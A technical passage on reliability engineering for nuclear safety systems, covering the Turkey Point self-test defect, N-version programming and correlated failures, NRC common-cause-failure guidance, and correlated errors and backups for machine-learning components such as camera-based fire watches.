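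Each affected test lasted about an hour, so a sequencer in automatic mode could not respond properly for about five hours in every 16. Four of the five tests blocked a signal from the sequencer's own part of the plant, and the fifth blocked a signal from the other reactor. Florida Power & Light put the chance of a missed response at 25% for the first kind of signal and 6.25% for the second. All four sequencers had the same defect, and if their test cycles lined up, all four would be blocked at once.

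The defect stayed hidden for three years. The logic designer and the independent verifier both overlooked how the inhibits and the test logic interacted, and nobody had tried real signals during every step of the self-test. Full safeguards tests in 1992 and 1993 passed with the self-test running. In May 1994 a different pump failed to start after a false emergency signal, and staff attributed the failure to an intermittent fault because they could not reproduce it. Once they knew about the defect, they could reproduce the failure at will on a simulator. The NRC had issued a notice in February 1993 about a related weakness at another plant, but its inspectors found that the utility's response had not dealt with the self-test problem.

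A watchdog on the processor would not have caught this, because the program was running on schedule and executing the logic its designer had written.

The utility's first evaluation found that a large pipe break could lead to core damage even if the operators stepped in. By July 1995, with new calculations from Westinghouse, it expected no core damage if operators started the equipment by hand within four minutes. Six control-room crews had tried this on a simulator, and when outside power was available the slowest took 3 minutes 15 seconds, which left 45 seconds to spare. The utility estimated that the defect raised the yearly probability of core damage by about 2 in a million, or 3.2%, but that estimate relies on operators starting the equipment in time.

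The immediate remedy was to switch off the automatic self-test and have staff inspect the front panels every eight hours and the inside of the cabinets every 24 hours. Further reviews found two more errors, both dependent on precise timing. One could prevent a containment spray pump from starting automatically if a pressure signal arrived within a particular 60-millisecond window. The NRC issued a notice of violation over design control, and Goldberg (1995) responded for the utility in *Reply to a Notice of Violation*.

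The NRC's later guidance lets designers either build self-test equipment to the same safety class as the system it tests, or keep it separate enough that no failure of the test can block the safety function. Separation looks like the stronger option, because Turkey Point's self-test was part of a controller in the highest electrical safety class and that classification did not keep the defect out.

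### A stalled model and a frozen picture

When the program contains a trained model, such as the one that reads gauges from camera images, the inference (the calculation that turns an input into an output) may hang or finish too late. The signal then does not arrive, and the watchdog acts as it would for any other program. If the data link fails, the watchdog will time out if the program waits for a new picture before it signals, but not if the program carries on with the last picture in memory.

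In the second case, the model keeps reading the same frozen picture on schedule and reports a steady value. Healthy gauges often give steady values too, so an operator has little reason to doubt it. A frozen camera used to watch for fire may still show an empty room after a fire has started.

A frame counter catches most such failures. The camera gives each picture a number one higher than the last. If the number has not advanced, the receiving program rejects the picture and withholds its watchdog signal. The camera has to add the number, because a counter at the receiving end would count each repeated picture as new. A time stamp is also useful, because a link that delivers every picture ten seconds late would pass the counter check.

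Neither addition detects a fault further upstream, such as an image sensor that stops updating while the camera's electronics keep numbering pictures. A small blinking light in the camera's view would expose that fault if the program checks that the light changes. This check would not detect a model that misreads up-to-date pictures.

### How long can an inference take?

A network usually performs the same number of steps for every picture, but the time those steps take can vary. Large models often run on graphics processors, chips that carry out many calculations in parallel. Programs sharing such a chip may delay one another when they need the same memory or data paths, and the chip may reduce its speed when it gets hot.

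Nuclear reviewers want an upper bound on a program's execution time. Preckshot, in *Reviewing Real-Time Performance of Nuclear Reactor Safety Systems*, wrote for the NRC in 1993 that analysts can find one if the code obeys certain restrictions. That guidance did not cover computations with no time limit. The NRC's 2015 draft counts interrupts, multitasking and dynamic scheduling among risky design practices, and a graphics processor shared by several programs may depend on all three. A developer can run a model a million times and record the slowest run, but a rare burst of memory traffic could still produce a slower one.

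Where a safe state exists, the watchdog can turn this safety problem into an availability problem. The designer takes the timeout from the safety analysis, and any inference that exceeds it counts as a failure, whatever the cause. The drawback is unnecessary trips. A computer with a 50-millisecond cycle completes about 1.7 million cycles a day, so if one inference in a million overran the timeout, the watchdog would act nearly twice a day, which no plant operator would tolerate for long.

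Abella, Cazorla and colleagues (2023), in *Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains*, propose a small, dependable processor to supervise a fast one. This "safety island" would provide watchdog services, measure traffic on shared parts of the chip, limit each program's use of them, and pause a program that slows down a critical one. They developed the idea for cars and aircraft. If the island is a separate chip, designers can reuse it with different processors, but it has less information about what happens inside them and may respond more slowly. Designers would have to include that delay in the timing budget.

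### Corrupted weights

Radiation or a failing memory cell can flip a single bit of a stored weight, and the effect depends heavily on which bit. In the common 32-bit number format, flipping the lowest bit of a weight of 0.5 changes it by about 0.00000006, while flipping the highest bit of the exponent changes the weight to roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸. The model performs the same number of multiplications either way, so the watchdog signal still arrives on time.

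A checksum detects this kind of damage. Engineers calculate a short number from all the approved weights and store it separately. In service, the computer repeats the calculation and compares the results. The computer has to check the copy of the weights that the processor is using, because the copy in a graphics processor's memory can be damaged while the file on disk is still correct.

The check also takes time. Suppose the weights occupy 100 megabytes and the computer checks one megabyte per 50-millisecond cycle. A full pass takes five seconds, and a corrupted weight could affect the output for that long, five times the response time in the earlier example. Error-correcting memory is faster because it can repair a single flipped bit as the processor reads it.

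Checksums do not cover errors in the arithmetic. Abella and colleagues describe a method from the car industry that does, in which two identical processor cores run the same program slightly out of step. A disturbance that hits both cores reaches them at different points in the calculation, so their results should differ, and comparing them exposes the fault. Neither method detects a wrong model, because both cores would produce the same wrong answer and a matching checksum shows only that the weights are the ones the engineers approved.

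### Reference inputs with known answers

A known-answer test covers more of the system. The computer periodically runs the model on a stored input, such as a picture of a gauge, and compares the output with a recorded one. Damaged weights, faulty arithmetic or the wrong software version can all cause a mismatch. Recording the approved model's own output makes more sense than recording the gauge's true value. If the approved model reads 50.2 on a gauge that shows 50, a tolerance wide enough to accept that error could also hide some damage.

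Turkey Point shows how such a test can go wrong. The designer of a fire-watch system has to show that a test picture of flames cannot set off a real alarm, that any block on the outputs ends when the test ends, and that a real fire will still trigger the alarm at every stage of the test. The timing budget also has to include the time the test takes.

A pass shows that the computer produced the expected output for that input at that moment, but not that all the weights are intact. In many networks, a unit outputs zero whenever its inputs add up to a negative number. If the reference picture leaves a unit at zero, the weights that multiply its output have no effect on the result, so damage to them can go undetected. More reference pictures would test more of the network, though a designer could not easily show that they tested all of it. A stored picture also bypasses the camera and the data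 link, so the test does not check them.

Running the test every minute gives 1,440 passes a day. Each pass is new evidence about the hardware, but repeated passes add no evidence about the model's accuracy because its weights are fixed. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2022) makes the underlying point about software in general, that a program can be correct for one set of data and wrong for another. It also says that its positions continue to apply to machine learning.

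The fire detector that learned to flag firemen as fire could pass a reference test that used a picture of flames every time the test ran. Its weights would match their checksum, its pictures would be fresh, and its answers would arrive on time. Finding the error requires checking whether the output itself is plausible.

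## Does separately written software fail separately?

Engineers can check whether an output is plausible by having a second program calculate it too. Since identical copies share their design faults, a separate team may write the second program. How much this helps depends on how often both programs fail on the same demand, an occasion when the plant needs the protective function.

Identical copies sometimes survive a software fault because their inputs and internal states are never exactly the same. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, cite records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software slightly out of step and survived 82% of the failures that software caused. Many software faults appear only when the operating system is in a particular state, which may not occur on both machines at once. Trip channels have separate sensors,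 so their readings also differ slightly. These small differences don't help if the code mishandles every pressure above a certain value, because all four readings will soon be above it.

### Building in a difference

The most direct approach is to run a second program and compare the results. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two systems that do this. On the Airbus A310, two programs on separate microprocessors controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed by too much. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg and turned the signals red if the results differed. With three or more versions, a voter can accept the majority answer and keep the system running. Engineers call this N-version programming.

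A designer can let either program shut the reactor down on its own, so a reactor trip does not need a comparison or a vote. Protection then fails only if both programs fail on the same demand. The drawback is that false trips add up. If each program causes one every ten years, the pair causes about one every five.

Designers can also vary the platform the software runs on. Boeing used different processors in its 777 but decided against separately written software. Its engineers argued that keeping the versions separate would restrict the communication between software and system engineers that guards against mistakes in the requirements.

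Nuclear plants can also use a diverse actuation system, which trips the reactor or starts emergency equipment if the main digital system fails to. It may be a different digital design or an analogue one, which has no software and so cannot share a software fault with the main system. It may also measure a different quantity.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Predictions that N-version programming would give very high reliability depended on the assumption that separately written versions fail independently. Knight, at the University of Virginia, and Leveson, at the University of California, Irvine, tested that assumption. Their students wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, nine in Virginia and 18 in California. The program uses radar reflections to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. To decide, it checks 15 geometric conditions, such as whether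 a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius.

The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other. They accepted a version only after it had passed 200 random tests, and they used a different set for each version so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. They then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests in an earlier project.

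Individually, the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would be expected to fail together on only about 126 tests. The observed count was 100 standard deviations above that prediction, far more than Knight and Leveson needed to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

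In an even starker case from their table of shared failures, one Virginia version failed on 323 tests, and one California version failed on all of them too. The California version failed on fewer than one test in a thousand overall, so chance alone would probably have produced no overlap.

About half of the faults involved more than one version. More than one student checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a straight line. This caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version also failed on all 37 of those tests. But the same mistake does not always cause failures on the same tests. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. That mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures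 in each of the four versions, but only eight tests made more than one of them fail.

Different mistakes can also make programs fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson later explained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that many of the shared failures came from faults that looked unrelated and were sometimes in quite different parts of the programs. The same kind of input exposed those faults.

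### The dispute over the experiment

The reply mainly addressed Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students. They had argued that the experiment used a casual process, student programmers, a small problem and too little testing, and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In their own study of six versions, each written in a different programming language, they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

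Knight and Leveson replied that testing independence requires failure rates, which the UCLA study had not published, and that counts of identical faults are not enough. They also noted that identical faults made up a larger share of those found after acceptance, when testing found five more faults, two of them identical. The UCLA study's 64-page specification had prescribed the algorithms in detail, which left the programmers less room to differ. A NASA-led experiment with 20 programs, developed by a method close to UCLA's, also rejected independence, and one of the critics was on its team.

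Knight and Leveson clearly had the stronger argument on independence. Whether a stricter process would reduce shared failures was a separate question, and neither side had run the controlled comparison needed to answer it. Years later, one of the critics, Michael Lyu, still called the correlation of faults a debatable topic in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, written with Cai and Vouk.

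The researchers who ran the experiment never claimed it proved that diversity doesn't work, though it is sometimes cited that way. Single versions failed on average 7 times in 10,000 tests, while groups of three with a majority vote failed on average 0.4 times, about 17 times less often. But as Littlewood and colleagues point out, some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single versions. A plant uses one particular group, so the average may not describe its reliability.

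### Why independent teams produce dependent failures

Eckhardt and Lee had offered an explanation a year before the 1986 paper, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). They imagine a large population of programmers who could each write a version from the same specification. For a given demand x, θ(x) is the proportion of those versions that would fail, which is high for hard demands and near zero for easy ones. The probability that a randomly chosen version fails on a randomly chosen demand is the average of θ over all demands, written E[θ].

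Now choose two versions independently. On one particular demand x, each fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all demands gives E[θ²]. The variance of θ, which measures how much the difficulty varies from one demand to another, is E[θ²] − (E[θ])². Rearranging this gives the result:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

An engineer who multiplies the two failure probabilities gets only the first term. Because a variance cannot be negative, the true probability that both versions fail is never lower than that product, and it equals the product only if every demand is equally hard.

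Suppose θ is 0.01 on a tenth of demands and zero on the rest. The average version then fails with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. If two versions failed independently, both would fail with probability 0.001² = 10⁻⁶. The actual probability is 0.1 × 0.01² = 10⁻⁵, ten times higher. The difference, 9 × 10⁻⁶, is the variance of θ.

If the first version fails, the demand must have come from the hard tenth, where the second version fails one time in a hundred instead of its overall rate of one in a thousand. This can happen even if the teams did not copy from each other or learn from the same textbook.

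The table keeps the average version equally reliable, with a failure probability of 0.001, and concentrates the difficulty on fewer and fewer demands.

| Where versions can fail | θ on those demands | Probability that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| All demands | 0.001 | 10⁻⁶ |
| One demand in 10 | 0.01 | 10⁻⁵ |
| One demand in 100 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁴ |
| One demand in 1,000 | 1 | 10⁻³ |

In the last row every version fails on the same demands, so a second version is worthless.

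Eckhardt and Lee also applied their model to majority voting. They took versions that fail on average twice in 10,000 demands and assumed a spread of difficulty that they considered reasonable. If the versions failed independently, five would be enough to bring the probability of a wrong majority below one in a billion, but under their model it takes 17. Adding versions can even make a wrong majority more likely on demands where more than half of the population of versions fails.

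Nobody can measure θ(x) for a real trip system, since that would take a large number of separately written versions. The formula also describes an average pair, and a particular pair might fail on entirely different demands. But the model does show that an assessor cannot assume that two versions that each fail once in a thousand demands make a system that fails once in a million. The assessor has to measure the pair itself, or argue that one channel is simple enough to have no faults, which leads to a different kind of bound.

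### Making the teams work differently

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, all the teams draw from the same population, so they all find the same demands hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered teams that have to use different methods, such as different languages, algorithms or test procedures. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ₁ and θ₂, and the probability of joint failure becomes:

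P(both fail) = E[θ₁θ₂] = E[θ₁] × E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

The covariance replaces the variance and, unlike a variance, can be negative. This happens when demands that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the pair then fails together less often than it would if the failures were independent.

In the example above, suppose a tenth of demands are hard for each method, with θ = 0.01 on those demands. If the hard demands are the same for both methods, the joint failure probability is 10⁻⁵, as before. If half of each method's hard demands are also hard for the other, the probability falls to 5 × 10⁻⁶. If the overlap is 1% of all demands, as expected by chance, the probability is 10⁻⁶, the same as under independence. If there is no overlap, the probability is zero.

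In practice, it is difficult to tell whether a difference in method changes which demands are hard. The students who forgot about the 180-degree angle had a gap in their knowledge of geometry, which a different programming language would probably not have filled. Measuring a different physical quantity seems more promising, because the second program then solves a different problem. Even so, a plant can't demonstrate a negative covariance without many versions written by each method.

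### What the US rule requires

In Revision 9 of Branch Technical Position 7-19 (May 2024), the NRC tells its reviewers to check that the applicant has assumed a shared software fault and worked out what would happen. The NRC does not ask applicants to prove that their software is free of such faults. The position is guidance, so an applicant may depart from it but has to justify the alternative.

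For a system as important as the reactor trip, the applicant must examine each event in the plant's safety analysis, such as a loss of outside power, assuming that the shared fault disables the protective function at the same time. An unwanted action, such as pumps starting for no reason, also counts as an event. To decide how far a fault could spread, reviewers can divide the system into blocks, such as a computer or a software routine, whose internal failures can credibly be assumed to stay inside. Functions that use blocks with the same software may fail together.

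This approach goes back to NUREG/CR-6303, a 1994 NRC technical report. A second report, NUREG/CR-7007 (2010), sets out strategies for adding diversity and a method for scoring how much a design has. The NRC warns that nobody has benchmarked the scoring method and that applicants should not rely on it alone.

The applicant can deal with an assumed failure in several ways:

| Remedy | What the applicant has to show |
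|---|---|
| Diversity inside the digital system | Each part can perform the function alone, and the parts share no power supply, memory or maintenance tool that could disable them all |
| Testing | Every combination and sequence of inputs, and every path through the logic, gives the right output |
| Another design technique, such as a watchdog that does not depend on the system's software | Which shared faults it covers, and how it prevents or limits their effects |
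| An existing or new diverse system | The same fault is unlikely to disable it, and it works under the conditions of the event; it need not be safety-related |
| Action by the operators | They can do it reliably in the time available, with controls that the fault does not affect |
| Accepting the consequences | Radiation releases and damage to the plant's barriers stay within set limits |

Testing is a practical remedy only for very simple devices, because it has to cover every possible input. Four 16-bit readings have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations, and a computer that tried a million per second would need more than 500,000 years to test them all, even without counting the different sequences in which they might arrive. A model that takes camera images as input has vastly more possible inputs, so it cannot be tested this way.

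Whichever remedy the applicant chooses, the control room normally also needs displays and manual controls that the same fault is unlikely to disable. For equipment that matters less to safety, a simpler written assessment of design quality, development process and operating experience may be enough.

### What risk information changed

In May 2023, the NRC's commissioners approved a broader policy, which Revision 9 added to the review guidance. Applicants had relied mostly on diversity to deal with shared failures, but they may now also use the plant's risk assessment to argue that a particular shared failure matters too little to need a diverse backup.

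The applicant can assume that the shared failure is certain and recalculate the plant's risk. The failure is considered not risk significant if it adds less than one in a million to the yearly frequency of core damage and less than one in ten million to the yearly frequency of a large early release of radioactivity. Standard design and testing processes are then enough if the application also meets the NRC's wider principles, such as keeping adequate safety margins.

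Suppose a plant needs some function once in 100 years, and without it the remaining protections fail to prevent core damage one time in 100,000. Losing the function adds 10⁻⁷ a year to the core damage frequency, well below the limit. If the plant needed the function every year, losing it would add 10⁻⁵, and the applicant would have to provide a diverse backup or justify another remedy. The self-test defect at Turkey Point added about 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year by the utility's estimate, which would have exceeded the limit.

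This method is attractive because it avoids the hardest estimate, the probability that the software is wrong. An applicant may use a probability below 1 but must then justify it. The method still depends on a risk assessment that includes everything the fault could disable, and the NRC cautions that some assessments leave out parts of the digital system and the links between systems. Shorthill and colleagues developed their hazard analysis partly to fill this gap. It traces which shared failures can defeat a whole trip system, so that designers can add diversity where it matters most.

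### Is the second system worth having?

The US nuclear industry has long wanted more freedom to leave out the second system. *Guidance for Addressing Common Cause Failure* (2023), a draft from the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), argues that diverse systems add complexity, raise operating costs, draw resources away from work that matters more to safety, and leave some sources of common cause failure unaddressed. It proposes using diversity only where an engineering analysis supports it.

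Parts of this argument are hard to dispute. Two teams that receive the same mistaken requirement may both implement it faithfully. A second system also needs its own testing and maintenance. If both systems operate the same pumps, the designer has to add logic that decides which command takes priority, and that logic can also contain faults.

Cost is a weaker objection to a second version than it looks, because the fair comparison is with the cost of making a single version equally reliable. Littlewood and colleagues note that debugging has diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves reliability less. Beyond some point, a second version may be a cheaper way to improve reliability. It can also be simpler than the first. In one experiment they cite, a second version masked about 70%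 of the first version's failures. Diversity also protects against the risk that a single version turns out unusually bad, which a developer can't rule out in advance.

The case for a simple backup that measures something different is therefore much stronger than for a second full program written from the same specification. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people have started experimenting with many versions of a program from one specification. But cheaper versions are not necessarily more independent. Programs written by the same language model, like networks trained on the same data, may well fail on the same demands.

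## What can serve as a backup for a machine-learning component?

A backup takes over when a component fails or a check rejects its output. For a trained model, the candidates are a second trained model, a conventional algorithm, a different physical measurement and a human operator. The table compares them, assuming that the failure has already been detected.

| Backup | Faults it may share with the model | How fast it takes over | What the plant loses |
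|---|---|---|---|
| Second trained model | Gaps and wrong labels in the training data; pretrained parts; inputs that are hard for any model | At once, if it runs alongside | Little, if it is about as accurate |
| Conventional algorithm | The sensor and data link; a mistaken requirement | Within about one cycle, if it is already running | Efficiency or precision, or the whole function if it only moves the plant to a safe state |
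| Different physical measurement | Power, network and mounting; a blocked view | At once, if it runs alongside | Detail, and any event that the new sensor can't register |
| Human operator | The display; inputs that are also hard for people; trust in the model's answer | Seconds to an hour | Speed and continuous attention |

### A second trained model

Researchers have combined neural networks to improve reliability since at least the 1990s. In *Engineering Multiversion Neural-Net Systems*, Partridge and Yates (1996) built more networks than they needed and chose the best subset. The approach is now called N-version machine learning, after N-version programming, and researchers have tried it on malware detection, traffic signs and vehicle cameras.

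For the fire watch, Al Rashdan and colleagues suggest two models with different architectures and training sets. They doubt that a plant could show that the two are independent, because developers draw on public image collections and cannot always tell how much those collections overlap.

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, measured how often detectors fail together. They drove a car through a simulated town and ran several object detectors on 2,000 images from its centre camera, counting both missed objects and false detections as errors. The paper also gives the share of objects on which at least one of two detectors was wrong. Adding the share on which both were wrong gives the sum of their error rates, which sets an upper limit on how often both would be wrong if their errors were independent.

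| Pair of detectors | Both wrong | Most to expect if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n (same family) | 15.6% | 4.1% |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 9.6% | 3.4% |
| FCOS and SSD | 7.1% | 3.9% |

The two detectors from the same family failed together almost four times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. Even FCOS and SSD, the pair with the fewest shared errors, failed together nearly twice as often as independent detectors would. When five different detectors were used, all five still failed on the same 4.4% of objects.

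An ideal voter could correct every error that the detectors do not share, but real voting rules did much worse. On a standard accuracy score from 0 to 1, the best single detector reached 0.588. Four detectors together reached 0.609 when the vote kept anything that at least half of them had found. Adding a fifth, weaker detector lowered the score to 0.559, which is worse than using the best detector alone.

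### Why models fail together

If a kind of input is missing from the training data, every model trained on that data can fail on it. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, consider a rare kind of input that makes up a fraction p of all cases. If developers draw n training examples at random, the probability that none are of this kind is (1 − p)ⁿ, however many models they train on those examples. For example, if one fire picture in 10,000 shows an almost colourless flame, a training set of 10,000 pictures has a 37% chance of containing no such flame, and a set of 50,000 has a 0.7% chance.

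Cohen and colleagues also show that if each model has its own separately drawn data, the models' errors on any one input are independent. Across all inputs, the models still fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory.

Collecting separate data is expensive, so developers often start from a shared pretrained model instead. They take a network already trained on a large general collection, keep the layers that extract features from an image, and train only the last part on their own pictures. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, did this for four image tasks and found that the choice of pretrained network affected the error rates on all four similarly. This is evidence that a pretrained network's weaknesses carry over to models built on it, but it does not show that those models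 fail on the same pictures.

Language models provide more direct evidence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one benchmark, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. For two of Meta's models the figure was 97%, apparently because Meta had built one on the other. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, which makes it harder for a designer to find two accurate models that make different errors.

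Models that estimate a number can share errors too. Li and colleagues trained several kinds of model to predict house prices, and every pair had positively correlated errors. They then trained eight versions of one model, leaving a different input out of each, and the errors stayed moderately to strongly correlated. Two models that estimate an unmeasured reactor quantity from nearly the same sensors would probably also err in the same direction.

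Some apparent coincident errors are labelling mistakes in the test data. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ran 66 image classifiers on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a widely used public collection. All 66 disagreed with the label on 1,892 images. Human annotators who had rechecked the collection reached a decision on 1,833 of these. The label was wrong on 61% of those 1,833 images, and another 26% had a correct label but showed several objects. The clearest joint failures were the 204 images (0.4% of the collection) that showed one correctly labelled object that no classifier identified.

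An assessor who counts coincident errors should therefore check the labels first. Wrong labels in the training data are more dangerous, because they can cause the same error in every model trained on them. For example, if annotators marked steam as smoke, two separately designed fire detectors could both raise an alarm at a steam leak.

Other inputs are ambiguous even with a correct label. *RBT4DNN* (2025) tested three ImageNet classifiers against four written requirements and found 932 failures, 36.3% of which were shared by all three. In many of the shared failures, the classifiers reported a large flower when the required answer was the moth in the same picture.

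In *Ten Architectures, One Error*, Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect in airborne sensor data covering 204 wavelengths of light. They trained ten very different models to identify the land cover in each pixel and tested them on 39,191 pixels. All ten were wrong on 1,779 of them. If each model had missed a third of the pixels independently, we would expect all ten to be wrong on fewer than one pixel. In most of the shared errors, the models mistook one particular type of land cover for another. The researchers attribute this to the two types looking too similar at the recorded wavelengths. All ten models also learned from the same small part of one scene, which may have contributed.

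*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that models can agree in this way simply because the same inputs are hard for all of them. The backup fails whatever the cause, but the remedy differs. More varied data can fill a gap in the training set, while an ambiguous signal calls for a different sensor.

### Voting on numbers

Trip channels vote yes or no, whereas a gauge reader produces a number. Two correct models will rarely produce exactly the same number, so the voter needs a tolerance. If two models differ by more than the tolerance, the comparison does not show which is wrong. The voter can then switch to another backup or use the more cautious value, which is the higher one for a pressure with an upper limit.

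With three models, the voter can take the middle value, or median, to exclude a single bad reading. If the models read 50.1, 50.4 and 70, the median is 50.4, while the average is 56.8. But if two models misread the needle in the same way and the readings are 50.1, 70 and 71, the median is 70 and the correct reading looks like the outlier.

Another option is to give more weight to the votes of models with better records. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) uses weighted voting to recognize road signs and cites a 2018 proposal to use it for steering a vehicle. A good average record does not help much on a rare input that the best model gets wrong.

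Voting on commands device by device can also fail when every controller is correct. Suppose three controllers respond correctly to a rising pressure, one by opening a valve, another by slowing a pump and the third by cutting a heater. For each device, two of the three controllers command no change, so the median command is no change and the pressure keeps rising. The voter has to choose one controller's complete set of commands instead.

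A voter that compares object detectors needs a tolerance for position. Nagao and Machida divide the area where two boxes overlap by the total area they cover, and treat the boxes as the same object if the result is at least 0.5. If two boxes are 10 units square and one is shifted sideways by 3 units, they overlap by 70 square units and cover 130, which gives 0.54 and counts as a match. With a shift of 4 units, the result is 0.43, and the voter treats them as two objects. For a fire watch, it makes sense to accept an alarm from either model, although this causes more false alarms.

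### A conventional algorithm

A conventional algorithm avoids most of these shared causes because it has no training data. One objection is that if the algorithm can do the job, the plant doesn't need the model.

The usual reply is that the backup has an easier job. A learned controller might follow changes in grid demand closely and save fuel, while its backup only has to hold the power steady or reduce it. A PID controller with fixed settings can often do that, and one did so in the simulation study where the learned signal failed.

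A simple rule-based backup works well when the plant has a safe state that the rule can reach. It also makes assessment easier, because the safety argument can rest mainly on code that a reviewer can read. The case for using the model is then economic and depends on how rarely the backup has to act. A backup that shuts the plant down may be tolerable if it acts once in ten years, but if it acts once a month, the shutdowns would probably cost more than the model saves.

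The backup can take over within about one cycle if it is already running. If the backup is a PID controller, the designer has to make its accumulated error track the model's commands, or the valve may jump at the handover. The backup also has to control the plant from whatever state the model leaves it in, so the system must switch while the plant is still in a state the backup can handle.

The reply is weaker for perception. Before deep networks, engineers programmed fire detection by hand, using the colour, shape and movement of flames. Such a program could back up a trained fire detector, but its task is no easier, because it still has to find the fire. If both use the same camera, a frozen picture or a dirty lens disables both.

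### A thermal camera for the fire watch

Al Rashdan and colleagues suggest a thermal camera as a diverse backup for the fire-watch model. The camera measures infrared radiation and uses it to estimate the temperature of each part of the scene. A short program can raise the alarm if, for example, a patch of the picture stays above 150°C for several seconds. This program needs no training pictures, labels or pretrained network.

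The two cameras fail for different reasons. The model may miss a flame of an unusual colour, but the flame is still hot, so the thermal camera can detect it. The model that learned to flag firemen would raise a false alarm at a fireman in a corridor with no fire, but the thermal camera would show nothing near 150°C. The thermal camera may be slow to detect a smouldering cable inside a metal cabinet, because visible smoke can escape long before the cabinet gets hot. It can also raise a false alarm at a welding torch or a bare steam pipe.

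If both cameras run continuously and either can raise the alarm, there is no takeover delay. Suppose the model misses one fire in 50 and the thermal program misses one in 20. If the misses were independent, both would miss the same fire one time in 1,000. But if one fire in 200 starts behind equipment that blocks both views, the pair misses at least one in 200, five times the rate for independent misses. Moving the thermal camera to the opposite wall could then help more than buying a better one.

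Adding ordinary cameras is a weaker remedy. In Nagao and Machida's simulation, one detector using five cameras spaced 30 centimetres apart was wrong in every view on 9.7% of objects. Two different detectors sharing a single camera did about as well, at 9.6%.

Different sensors can still share electronics and software. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that frozen frames and delays can corrupt data before a vehicle combines its camera, radar and laser measurements. A fire watch that sends both video streams through one computer has the same weakness. If the designer replaces the temperature rule with a second neural network, pretrained layers shared by the two networks may bring back some of the common errors the new sensor was meant to avoid.

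### The human operator

Plants already have people who can serve as the backup. Al Rashdan and colleagues expect operators to resume the gauge readings or the fire watch if the camera system fails, provided the system reports its failure.

People and models can find the same inputs hard. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (*When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, 2026) trained five network designs to diagnose skin lesions from images, and all five misdiagnosed 823 of the images. When the researchers randomly shuffled each network's errors among the images, they usually got zero to three such cases. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, then examined 190 of the difficult images and 80 that every network had classified correctly. Their diagnoses matched the label 29.6% of the time on the difficult images and 66.2% of the time on the others.

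The comparison is between the hardest images and some of the easiest, so it overstates the gap from an average case. Even so, an operator who checks a doubtful gauge reading on the same blurred video may do little better than the model. A person on the spot is a much stronger backup than one at a screen, because someone at the gauge can see it clearly, and a fire watcher in the room can smell smoke and look behind the cabinet.

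How long a person may take depends on the function:

| Function | Time allowed | Can an operator be the backup? |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor trip, in the earlier timing example | 1 second | No |
| Starting emergency equipment at Turkey Point | 4 minutes | Barely; the slowest simulator crew took 3 minutes 15 seconds |
| Continuous fire watch | 15 minutes between visits | Yes, if someone is close by |
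| Hourly fire watch | 1 hour between visits | Yes |
| Gauge check once a day | Up to a day | Yes, on a normal round |

The time allowed for a backup to take over has to include the time it takes to notice the failure. If a fire-watch camera tests itself every five minutes and a watcher needs ten minutes to arrive, the room may go unwatched for 15 minutes. That gap fits easily between the checks of an hourly watch, but a continuous watch allows no gap.

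All of this assumes the operator realises the model is wrong. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) reviews the evidence on automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated answer instead of checking it. People may miss a problem because the system raised no alert, or follow wrong advice even when other evidence contradicts it. In one flight-simulator programme, pilots shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, although they had previously said they would not.

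The best measurements of how automated advice affects human judgment come from medicine. In several studies, clinicians changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases after receiving automated advice. In a large randomised study, accurate AI advice raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians an explanation of the biased advice made no significant difference. These clinicians were judging written cases, so the figures may not carry over to a control room, but any model that advises an operator raises the concern that wrong advice could make the operator less accurate.

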